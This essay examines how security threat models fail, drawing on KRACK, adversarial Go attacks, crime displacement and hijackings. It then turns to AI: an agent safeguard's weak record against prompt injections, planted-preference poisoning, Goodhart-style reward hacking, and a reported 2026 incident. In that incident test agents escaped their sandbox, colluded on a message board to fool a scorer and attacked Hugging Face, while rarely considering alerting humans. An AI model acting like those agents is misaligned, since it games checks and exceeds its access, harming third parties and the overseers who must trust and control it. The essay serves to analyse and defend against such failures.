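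In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed KRACK, an attack in which someone within radio range made a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. The attacker could then decrypt some traffic and, in some configurations, forge it.

KRACK did not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learned the key and nobody impersonated anyone during the handshake. The proof assumed that a secure handshake ended with both sides holding a secret key, but did not cover when or how often a device should install it. Premise 1 was true in the strongest sense available, but premise 2 was false. Messages sometimes go astray by accident, but it took an attacker to turn repeated installation into a way of reading someone else's traffic, so only the attack claim failed seriously.

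### Go programs and new opponents

KataGo, one of the best Go programs, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that usually beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged. The opponent was weak enough that human amateurs could beat it. The problem had not shown up in KataGo's games against strong players.

Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies in 2024. One added examples of the troublesome positions to the program's training, another trained the program against a succession of new attackers, and the third changed the type of neural network. Some of the hardened programs withstood known attacks, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against every hardened program, largely by finding variations on the original weakness.

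This counts against premise 1 or premise 2, depending on what the designers claimed. If they claimed that a hardened program resisted the known attacks, premise 1 was true for some of these programs, but premise 2 was false because an opponent could train a new attack. If they claimed that it resisted every opponent who followed the rules of Go, premise 1 was false. Designers can make premise 1 true by narrowing their claim, but premise 2 then has to cover everything they exclude.

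### AI agents and their owners

An AI agent acts through tools such as email and payment systems, and can harm the organisation that runs it as well as outsiders. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, tested a safeguard called Nous on both kinds of harm. Nous checks each proposed action against 46 fixed rules, uses a language model to judge the doubtful ones, and then checks for suspicious sequences of actions.

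On AgentHarm, a set of tests about crimes such as hacking and harassment, Nous stopped all 176 harmful cases and raised no false alarms on 176 harmless ones. AgentDojo has 27 prompt injections, most of which turn the agent against the organisation that runs it or the people it works for. Nous's rules alone stopped one of these, and the full system stopped four (14.8 per cent), including only one of the ten that involved financial harm.

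The rules relied on harmful actions looking harmful, for example by containing a suspicious system command, so they did not cover harm done through ordinary tools. A payment to a new account may be what the owner wants, or it may be theft, and Nous had no information about what the user had asked the agent to do. Zhang and Jiang estimate that with this information it could stop 40 to 60 per cent of the injections, though they found that just adding the user's goal to the text was not enough.

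Harm to owners is not inherently harder to spot. A general-purpose language model with no special rules caught 62.7 per cent of the AgentHarm cases and 59.3 per cent of the AgentDojo ones. Nous did much better than this model on one kind of harm and much worse on the other, which Zhang and Jiang attribute to rules that fitted particular tools. A developer who pooled the two sets of tests would report that Nous had stopped 180 of 203 harmful cases, or 89 per cent, but most of those cases would be irrelevant to an attacker who wanted the owner's money.

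Both claims in premise 2 are doubtful here. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer refund terms that the airline had not authorised, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. That year, the security company PromptArmor disclosed that a prompt injection could make Slack's AI assistant leak private access tokens. The 100 per cent result on AgentHarm is also weaker evidence for premise 1 than it looks, because Zhang and Jiang used a fixed set of cases and nobody adapted the attacks to Nous.

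### Is the boundary merely badly drawn?

A critic could accept all these cases and say they show only poor workmanship. The designers of the digit classifier should have considered the background, the Wi-Fi proof should have covered key installation, and Nous should have known what the user wanted. On this view, the argument from tests to safety is sound, and designers just need a better boundary.

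This is right for some failures. Gruss asks whether threat models merely reflect what people know at the time. He observes that many now include side channels, which are clues such as timing that a system gives off while it works, but others still omit them even though everyone in the field knows about them. He says this is because people often want to ignore the problem. In one of his examples, an attacker must guess a six-digit login code inside a confidential virtual machine. If each guess revealed only whether the whole code was right, the attacker might need a million attempts. But the machine's behaviour revealed how many digits were right, so 60 attempts were enough. A vendor who leaves out a known threat of this kind has drawn the boundary badly.

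Redrawing a boundary can also work. Manufacturers fixed KRACK with software updates, without having to replace WPA2. Kang and colleagues' classifiers averaged 14.0 against the six unforeseen attacks with ordinary training, and 50.7 when trained against changes of limited overall size instead of changes to every pixel.

But a wider boundary does not always give more protection. When Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against both kinds of change together, the training took twice the computing power and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a defence that withstands every attack on a list may still fail when an attacker combines them. In their simple setting, a weaker pixel change combined with a smaller rotation did more damage to a common type of classifier than either change alone at full strength, and they found the same effect in neural networks.

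The new boundary also needs new tests. Zhang and Jiang wrote 300 further cases of harm to owners, and the full version of Nous caught 85.3 per cent of them. They warn that this is not an independent test, because they wrote the cases after tuning the system. Kang and colleagues likewise ask designers not to train on their six attacks, because testing a classifier on attacks it has already seen would not show how well it copes with unforeseen ones. Once designers include a threat in their boundary, a good result against it is weaker evidence about threats they have not thought of. Adding another check of the same kind may not help either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that none of 11 checks on training data reliably removed a planted preference, and they advise developers to audit the trained model as well.

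The critic's deeper difficulty is to show that a boundary is complete. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, treat a threat model as a rule that lists, for each input, all the altered versions an attacker may use. Let *S* be the threat model that designers trained against, and *T* the one that describes the real attacker. If *S* contains everything in *T*, the risk under *T* can't be greater than the risk under *S*, and a good result carries over. If *T* contains everything in *S* and more besides, the risk under *T* is at least as large, but the designers don't know by how much. The gap between the true risk and the measured one then has two parts:

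(risk under *T* − risk under *S*) + (risk under *S* − measured risk under *S*).

Testing more pictures under the same rule makes the measured risk more accurate, which shrinks only the part in the last brackets. No test inside the boundary could distinguish two classifiers that behave identically on everything in *S*, even if one of them failed on everything else in *T*.

Dai and colleagues found a condition under which protection does extend further. The part in the first brackets is small if the features a classifier extracts from a picture change little across everything in *T*. Training that keeps these features steady across *S* improved results against several unforeseen attacks. But designers who don't know *T* cannot check the condition. They have to assume that features that are steady inside the boundary will also be fairly steady outside it, which no test inside the boundary can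 confirm.

Some sets are small or simple enough that designers can check every case or prove a theorem about all of them. Such a result covers the whole set, but it cannot establish that the set contains every way harm can reach the system, because that is a claim about the world. The Wi-Fi proof covered every possible run of the handshake it modelled, but it did not cover key installation. As Gruss says, "We cannot model all threats." He adds that a model never quite matches reality and becomes ever more complex as it gets closer.

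Even if nobody can show that a boundary is complete, engineers can still call a bridge safe from accidents, because that claim does not need a complete list of what might cause harm. Suppose that a system has handled 1,000 ordinary cases without harm, and that future cases will arise in the same way. The designers can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases are harmful, even if nobody has thought of some of the possible causes. If the rate were higher, 1,000 harmless cases in a row would occur less than one time in 20.

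The attack claim has no such shortcut, because an attacker need not choose a case that resembles those 1,000. People defending the claim can still argue that the attackers they fear lack the access, money or motive to do harm outside the boundary. They would need evidence about those attackers, and would have to review it whenever an attack became cheaper or the system acquired something more valuable to steal.

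## When attackers stay inside the boundary

Most Internet users ignore most security advice, yet few of them are regularly harmed. This would be hard to explain if attackers exploited every gap they knew about. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley attributes this to what attacks cost the attackers. If he is right, the attack claim, that no attacker can gain by going outside the boundary, may hold for many people whose security is full of known holes.

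### Attackers who need a profit

The traditional threat model in computer security has one defender, Alice, facing one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying different attacks until one works. Alice is safe only if she blocks them all. Herley accepts this model for some targets, but it cannot apply to everyone, because users far outnumber attackers. When he wrote, the Internet had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would have meant 1,000 users per attacker.

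Applying this model to everyone also rules out sensible trade-offs. If Alice must block every attack, blocking nine out of ten is worth no more than blocking none, so she has no reason to prioritise software that records her typing over strangers looking over her shoulder. Most experts don't believe this literally, and they usually add that protection should match the value of what it protects. Herley objects that people can't tell from this advice which attacks to neglect.

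He proposes a simple test for attackers who want money. Their average gain must exceed their average cost, counting failed attacks. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which can be harder than breaking in. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the thefts, and stolen bank details sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

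Attacks also differ in how their costs grow with the number of targets. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, as with a fraudulent email sent to millions. Such attacks are cheap but conspicuous, so they attract both defenders and rival criminals. Most types of attack are not scalable. An attacker who gets past security questions by finding out where each victim went to school does about as much work for the thousandth victim as for the first.

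### Finding a worthwhile victim

An attacker who cannot afford to attack everyone has to choose, and profitable victims may be rare and hard to recognise. Let *d* be the share of people who would be worth attacking, and *T* the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When *d* is small, Herley shows that whatever signs the attacker uses to pick victims must be at least

*T* ÷ *d*

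times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the signs must be about 500 times as common.

Few tests are that good. Herley cites mammograms, which give a positive result for about 94 per cent of women with breast cancer and 6.5 per cent of women without it, a ratio of 14.5. A criminal who could spot worthwhile victims equally well would find one in about 690 attacks. He could be stricter about whom he attacked, but would then miss most of the worthwhile victims. He also needs many profitable victims before he can learn what they have in common.

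On this basis, the journal version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, advises everyone to defend against scalable attacks. It recommends neglecting attacks that need separate work for each victim, where good victims are rare or hard to recognise, or where access is hard to turn into money. One example is spying on a screen or keyboard from close by. Banks could also create fake accounts to waste attackers' time and make real accounts harder to find.

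This is a good argument about large populations and petty fraud, but it covers only attackers who want money. The journalist Mat Honan lost much of his data to people who spent several hours taking over his accounts and wiping his devices. Herley thinks anyone trying to make money from those accounts would have been disappointed, so the profit test would have classed this as an attack to ignore, despite Honan's loss.

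Which attacks are profitable can also change. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one of several possible strategies. It has since become a major criminal business because victims pay the attacker directly. Herley admits that defenders must make some of these judgments after the event. That is tolerable if the first few victims lose a little money, but not if the first successful attack does irreparable damage.

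### Burglars who do not move next door

Criminologists have tested for displacement, in which offenders switch to another place, time, target or method when someone blocks their usual crime. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that nobody protected.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Of these, 102 contained some evidence on displacement or diffusion, and they provided 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the measure had achieved.

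The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat these percentages as a general guide, and explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Evaluators also miss displacement to places or methods they do not measure, so the true share of cases with displacement could be higher.

A later review of police operations concentrated on small areas reached a similar conclusion. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) judged displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits more likely. However, an evidence map from the research funder 3ie gives the journal version a confidence rating of "low".

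One plausible reason for diffusion is that offenders do not know exactly where the protection ends. A burglar who hears that police are watching a neighbourhood may avoid the streets around it too. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that the attacker knows the system, which is prudent even though the average burglar does not.

Displacement also affects defenders differently. If a new lock sends a burglar next door, the householder is protected but the town is no safer. She has a problem only if he comes in through her window instead. Studies that count crimes in nearby streets mostly measure displacement to other targets, whereas a threat boundary fails when the attacker finds another way into the same target.

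### Hijackers and metal detectors

Aircraft hijackings are a better test of whether attackers change their methods. Evans, in *Aircraft Hijacking*, counted 277 hijacked aircraft from 1969 to 1972. In the first eight months of 1973, after American airports had installed metal detectors, hijackers took nine foreign aircraft and no American ones. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, counted attempts by where the flight began, and found 39 on flights from the United States in 1969 and two in 1973. Eleven hijackings took place from 1973 to 1976, and they cite an estimate by the economist William Landes that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the new screening and with the risk of capture unchanged.

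Metal detectors protected aircraft, but some terrorists apparently turned to other targets. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly figures for international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks.

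Protecting embassies similarly reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations in the long run. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, add that the earlier attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. They conclude that governments should steer terrorists towards less harmful methods and make every method harder, for example by cutting off terrorists' money.

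Later work supports some displacement but leaves its size uncertain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, reports a meta-analysis of five airport security studies from *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006). On average, hijackings fell by about six per unit of time and other attacks rose by about seven, with no significant change in the total. But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are not all independent. Lum and colleagues found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations of counterterrorism programmes among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism.

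In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a one-for-one exchange.

The hijackers' motives explain some of the confusion. Dugan and colleagues separated terrorists from people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. The 1973 measures significantly reduced attempts by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on attempts by terrorists. In their detailed data, which end in 1985, only five terrorist hijackings began in the United States, so most of the American decline must have been in hijackings by people with other motives. A group that wants publicity can kidnap a diplomat instead of hijacking a plane, but that alternative is no use to someone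 who wants to get to Cuba.

This fits poorly with the results of Enders and Sandler, because if terrorists kept hijacking aircraft at the same rate, the rise in kidnappings may have had another cause. The two teams used different data and definitions, and Dugan and colleagues may have had too few terrorist cases to detect a modest fall. The detectors also can't be given sole credit, because within about a month of their introduction, Cuba and the United States agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and American airports had to station police at passenger checkpoints.

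Hijackers also copied each other. In November 1971, a man using the name D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and escaped by parachute, and many similar attempts followed. Robert Holden, whose research Dugan and colleagues cite, studied American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 and estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts, typically after about six weeks. In their own analysis, Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. Attackers who imitate what has worked may leave an untried gap alone for years, then exploit it in large numbers once someone has succeeded.

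### When moving is worth it

A blocked attacker can keep trying the protected route, move to another, or give up. The formula for the attacker's choice covers a single attempt, but moving often requires one-off work, such as learning a new method, that the attacker can reuse in many attempts.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* the value of success, *c* the cost of each attempt and *s* the one-off cost of moving. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt ends in capture, and *F* the penalty. If the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or someone catches him, he makes 1 ÷ (*p* + *q*) attempts on average, and moving is worth

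(*pv* − *qF* − *c*) ÷ (*p* + *q*) − *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 100, *p* is 0.1, *c* is 2 and *s* is 30, and that there is no risk of capture. An attacker who can try only once expects to lose 22 by moving, but one who can keep trying expects to gain 50, because he will eventually succeed and incurs the 30 only once.

The attacker may still prefer the protected route. If an attempt there succeeds 5 per cent of the time, half as often as on the new route, it is worth 60 to him because he already knows the method, so he keeps attacking inside the boundary. If better protection cuts his chance to 3 per cent, the protected route is worth only about 33, and he moves to the new one.

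Two other changes would each make him give up the new route. If success were worth only 40 to him, he would lose 10 by moving. He would also lose 10 if success were still worth 100 but each attempt carried a 5 per cent risk of capture, with a penalty of 100 if caught. The threat of punishment is therefore more effective against someone who needs many attempts, as long as each attempt exposes him to a new risk.

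Attackers are most likely to leave the boundary when they want something valuable from a particular defender, can learn another method easily, and can fail repeatedly with little loss or danger. If a house is well defended, a thief who wants a particular painting has to find another way in, whereas one who will take anyone's money can look for an easier victim. Some attackers have a specific goal but only one way to reach it, like the hijackers who wanted to go to Cuba, and defending that route well may be enough to stop them.

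The formula assumes that attackers know their chances, but they may not notice a defence or may misjudge it. Dugan and colleagues found that a 1972 order for tighter passenger screening had no clear effect on hijackings from American airports. They suggest that metal detectors worked better because would-be hijackers could see them. Hijackings of flights from other countries fell significantly after the order, although it did not apply there, so something else may have been responsible.

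### Attackers on AI systems

Many companies that use machine learning may never meet the attackers whom researchers worry about. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most of them should not adopt models built to resist adversarial examples. Such models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues discuss a 2022 survey of attacks on training data that identified no real-life examples. They do mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, but the Twitter users who taught it to produce racist messages needed no machine learning to do it.

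Their calculation compares the harm from ordinary mistakes with the harm from attacks. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model and *p* now the share of its inputs that come from attackers. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, a resistant model is worth using only if it loses less than *pA* in accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the resistant model must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate, and its extra training cost would raise that threshold.

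The answer depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If each successful attack cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, a resistant model would be the better choice by the same calculation with an accuracy of only about 87 per cent. Raff and colleagues recognise this, and give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the borrower may have moved the money beyond the reach of the courts. A greater weakness is that they treat *p* as fixed. A company may see few attacks because nobody has yet found a profitable one, and D.B. Cooper's imitators suggest that attacks can multiply quickly once somebody does.

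Automation could also weaken the limits that Herley described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researching and deceiving one victim costs a criminal $50 in labour and a success brings in $1,000. One attack in 20 must succeed for the criminal to break even. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, the criminal needs signs that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among other people. If software did the same work for 50 cents, only one attack in 2,000 would have to succeed, and the signs would need to be only five times as common. Signs as good as a mammogram would then be more than enough. Criminals would still have to recruit money mules, though, and an attack on millions of people would still be conspicuous.

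An attacker who wants to corrupt one important AI system faces fewer of these obstacles. He already knows his target, so he does not have to search for one, and if he wants sabotage or influence, he does not have to turn access into money. If he can get a copy of the model or build a similar one, he can also rehearse in private at little expense or risk. He may still fear discovery if he plants a secret loyalty, but otherwise his situation is close to the one in which attackers gain most by moving outside the boundary.

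The evidence about burglars therefore applies best to opportunists, such as fraudsters who would just as readily cheat another company's chatbot. A burglar has to travel, risks arrest at each house and may know only one way in. An automated search has none of these limits. Terrorist groups more closely resemble a determined attacker because they plan ahead and can often pursue the same cause in several ways, but even they have to find recruits and risk losing them.

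Tests that recruit people to break defences, like those of Nasr and colleagues, do not show how many attackers would try without an invitation. Companies could learn more by checking their own records for how often attackers tried something, what they tried next after a defence stopped them, and how many never came back. A company with thousands of similar customers could use those records to estimate its usual losses, but the owner of a single system that a government wanted to control would learn little from attackers who had given up.

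## Systems that search for gaps without a hostile person behind them

In the attacks described so far, a person who wanted to get past the defence started the search for a gap, even when software carried it out. But an AI system may learn a goal in training that nobody intended, then look for a way round whatever keeps it from that goal. If it searches well enough, it may find the weakest point in the defence, just as an attacker would.

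The CoinRun agent ran to the right whether or not that brought it to the coin. It did not search for gaps, and testers could measure how often it missed the coin.

### Measures that break down under pressure

Designers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something that tends to go along with it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional form, the proxy differs somewhat from the goal, and the difference matters when someone selects for the proxy. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal rise together, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy may not advance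 the goal. The extremal form corresponds fairly closely to accidents, and the adversarial form to attacks.

Suppose a company judges its telephone helpdesk by calls completed per hour. Each worker completes between five and twelve, and the faster ones also solve more problems. The company then uses a program to plan the work to maximise this number, and the program proposes one minute per call. Sixty calls an hour is far outside the range in which speed went with good service, and almost nobody gets any help. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this extremal form as optimisation that pushes a system beyond the range where a correlation holds, often with little or no warning.

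In the adversarial form, someone deliberately exploits the proxy. An employee who wants a bonus learns how the company counts calls, hangs up on difficult customers and records their calls as completed. If the company starts ringing back a sample of customers, he can stop hanging up on those who seem likely to complain. The scheduling program's output doesn't depend on how the company checks its work, so it would have proposed the one-minute calls with or without those checks.

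An AI system can be in the employee's position. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported experiments that optimised language models against an imperfect measure of quality. The researchers described the case where a model actively manipulates that measure as adversarial. They judged their models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might no longer hold once stronger models could.

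### Optimisation without an enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a hostile person is not essential to the problem. He makes the case in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. A security professional in the dialogue imagines a program that accepts one-kilobyte inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible ones. An input chosen without regard to the flaw has about a one in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of triggering it, so trying a billion such inputs a second would not reveal the flaw before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may be able to find one of the bad inputs deliberately.

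Carlini and colleagues made a similar point with their system that fails one time in a billion. Yudkowsky goes further. When another character suggests that security is hard because the opponent may be cleverer than the programmer, the professional calls this almost right. What matters is that some force is selecting for unusual states of the system and can reach states the programmer never imagined. An enemy is one such force, and a powerful AI system searching for the best way to do its job could be another.

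The dialogue also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from what Schneier called the security mindset. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries that someone will steal a password file hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would add little, because whoever can read one hidden place can probably read the others. A programmer with the security mindset tries to remove the assumption that nobody can read the file, for example by storing a one-way hash of each password, which can be used to check the password but not to recover it.

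Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this thinking to AI systems that may become smarter than their designers. It accepts that such a system should not be an adversary if all goes well, but holds that designers need similar scrutiny to get that far. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal, and it would still be doing what its formula specifies. Anyone who expects AIXI to obey assumes that no other course of action would bring it more reward, and a strong enough search will find any exception.

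The argument can also be made without mentioning goals. Designers are in danger only if one of their safety assumptions is false, and they are building systems whose main task is to learn what is true. The better a system becomes at this, the more likely it is to discover a truth that the designers had wrongly ruled out. For example, they might delete everything about a dangerous subject from the training data and assume that the system cannot learn it, but a capable system might reconstruct the missing material from the data that remains.

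This seems right about knowledge but incomplete about harm, because a gap that a system has discovered becomes dangerous only when somebody or something uses it. In the case of the deleted subject, a user who asks the right question might be enough. Without such a user, the system would need a goal of its own that the gap could help it achieve.

### Whether training "thinks back"

Some researchers reply that the comparison with security is misleading because the training process is not an opponent. The algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters does not study a defence and respond to it, as a burglar or codebreaker does. If designers find data and rewards that produce the goal they want, the algorithm will not look for another way to frustrate them.

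On this view, the real task is to get systems to generalise as intended, and there has been a lot of progress. Models trained on huge amounts of text can often infer what people mean from limited examples, where earlier systems relied on accidental features of the data. For instance, when examples fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial pattern, the language model RoBERTa was more likely to learn the rule if it had first been trained on more text.

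The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Those who say that training does not reason about how to get around defences accept that a finished system with the wrong goal might, and that its developers would then need to think like security engineers. Those who recommend the security mindset accept that the training algorithm isn't trying to trick anyone. They want developers to avoid creating a hostile AI because they expect the developers would lose a contest with it.

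They disagree mainly about how often training produces such a system. If most reasonable choices of data and reward lead to acceptable goals, designers can treat a bad goal as an ordinary engineering fault. If only a few do, designers have to examine every choice as though something will exploit its errors. Optimists add that extreme outcomes satisfy very few goals, so a system that was unsure of its goal, or had picked up human caution, would tend to avoid them. But this helps only if training reliably produces that uncertainty or caution.

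The dispute is mainly about how goals arise, while the comparison with an attacker depends on what the finished system does. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second.

| Origin of the goal | The system does not look for ways round a defence | The system looks for ways round a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of training | The CoinRun agent runs to the end wall | An agent leaves its test environment to improve its score |
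| Somebody planted it | A model repeats a planted preference whenever a subject comes up | A secretly loyal agent looks for more access to use for its principal |

Testing a defence on a random sample of ordinary situations is a poor guide to how well it will work against a system that searches, because the system can select a rare situation in which the defence fails. This is true even when the system's goal arose by accident.

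### Who counts as an adversary

In 2025, safety researchers at Google DeepMind divided the risks of advanced AI into four areas. In misuse, the adversary is a user with harmful aims. In misalignment, it is the AI system itself, because the system knowingly does something its developers did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, since the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, none of which is solely at fault.

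This scheme puts some accidents and some attacks in the same area. If an AI agent that manages a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs repair, the scheme counts that as a mistake. If the agent knows that its operators would forbid the overload and goes ahead anyway, that is misalignment, whether its goal came from a badly chosen reward or from a saboteur. Establishing what the system knew is difficult. The CoinRun agent presumably knew nothing about its designers' wishes, but a language model that has read about its own test may know a lot about them.

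Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk he describes as a provocation, he argues that the distinction makes sense only while AI systems are tools. Once they are agents, he argues, a person will misuse one by telling it to go and do something on its own, and what happens next may look the same as if the system had started without being told to.

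He finds that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring users for misuse requires much of the same equipment as monitoring AI systems for misalignment. A planted hidden trigger and a system that chooses when to turn against its developers both involve inputs that cause a drastic change in behaviour. A message from one AI that makes another do harm resembles a jailbreak, except that a person usually writes the jailbreak.

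Ngo thinks governments should pay more attention to who is acting and on what scale. Keeping a powerful model secret might hinder terrorists who want to make a biological weapon, but states that make such weapons will have their own AI systems, and their victims might be safer if everyone could use a good model for defence. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is also a different threat from one in use throughout a major army. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He says defenders would usually not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

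This is persuasive about stopping an existing coalition but less so about preventing one from forming, because access controls and the threat of punishment do little about a goal that emerges by accident.

### What OpenAI's sandbox was meant to stop

An incident in July 2026 offers a test of these positions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. For each task, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting one specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the tests without the safeguards in its products to find out what the models could do at their best.

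The agents could install software from an internal package store, which was supposed to let them avoid direct contact with the public internet. OpenAI says its controls were meant to address unauthorised network traffic, connections to prohibited destinations and too little visibility of what a model did on the network, and that they reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The controls did not guard against unexpected cooperation between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software, or indirect routes to the network.

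OpenAI had already received some warning. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package store. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the store, and in early July they used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, switched to a fresh copy of the store and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. They could no longer read the old messages, but OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while agents were using the store this way.

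METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, then worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done and why, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

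### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI did not intend this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

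The agents soon worked out how to produce a correct flag without exploiting anything. But in their chains of thought (the text a model generates as it works through a problem), they assumed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint work therefore went into fooling the scorer. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, and METR concluded that this seemed to be the main motive for the attack, more than stealing answers.

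METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 in helping other agents. The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

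OpenAI's report emphasises agents that sought solutions online in order to cheat, and Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Most agents had both reasons, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had run about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

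The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not examine how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An attacker can misunderstand a defence and still do damage while trying to get round it, and in this case the damage was to a company that had no part in the test.

In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often acknowledged they were exceeding their instructions, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, which it considered social engineering. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered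 alerting humans, but none in which an agent did so.

### How the positions fare

Google DeepMind's scheme classes the incident as misalignment because of what the agents knew, and OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Yet the agents were not trying to harm anyone in particular. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people. A system that knows about a restriction and works to get round it is an adversary in this sense, even if it is not malicious.

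For several days, Hugging Face had to defend itself against an attack whose source was unknown. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that during this time the company notified law enforcement and disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Cutting off the intruder's access would have been the right response whoever was behind it, which supports Ngo. The cause mattered more afterwards. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI responded by shutting down the model and changing its security and training, which would have done little about a criminal gang. Ngo's term is also a poor fit, because no human took part and the agents were mostly trying to get a pass mark, though they seized control of computers to do it.

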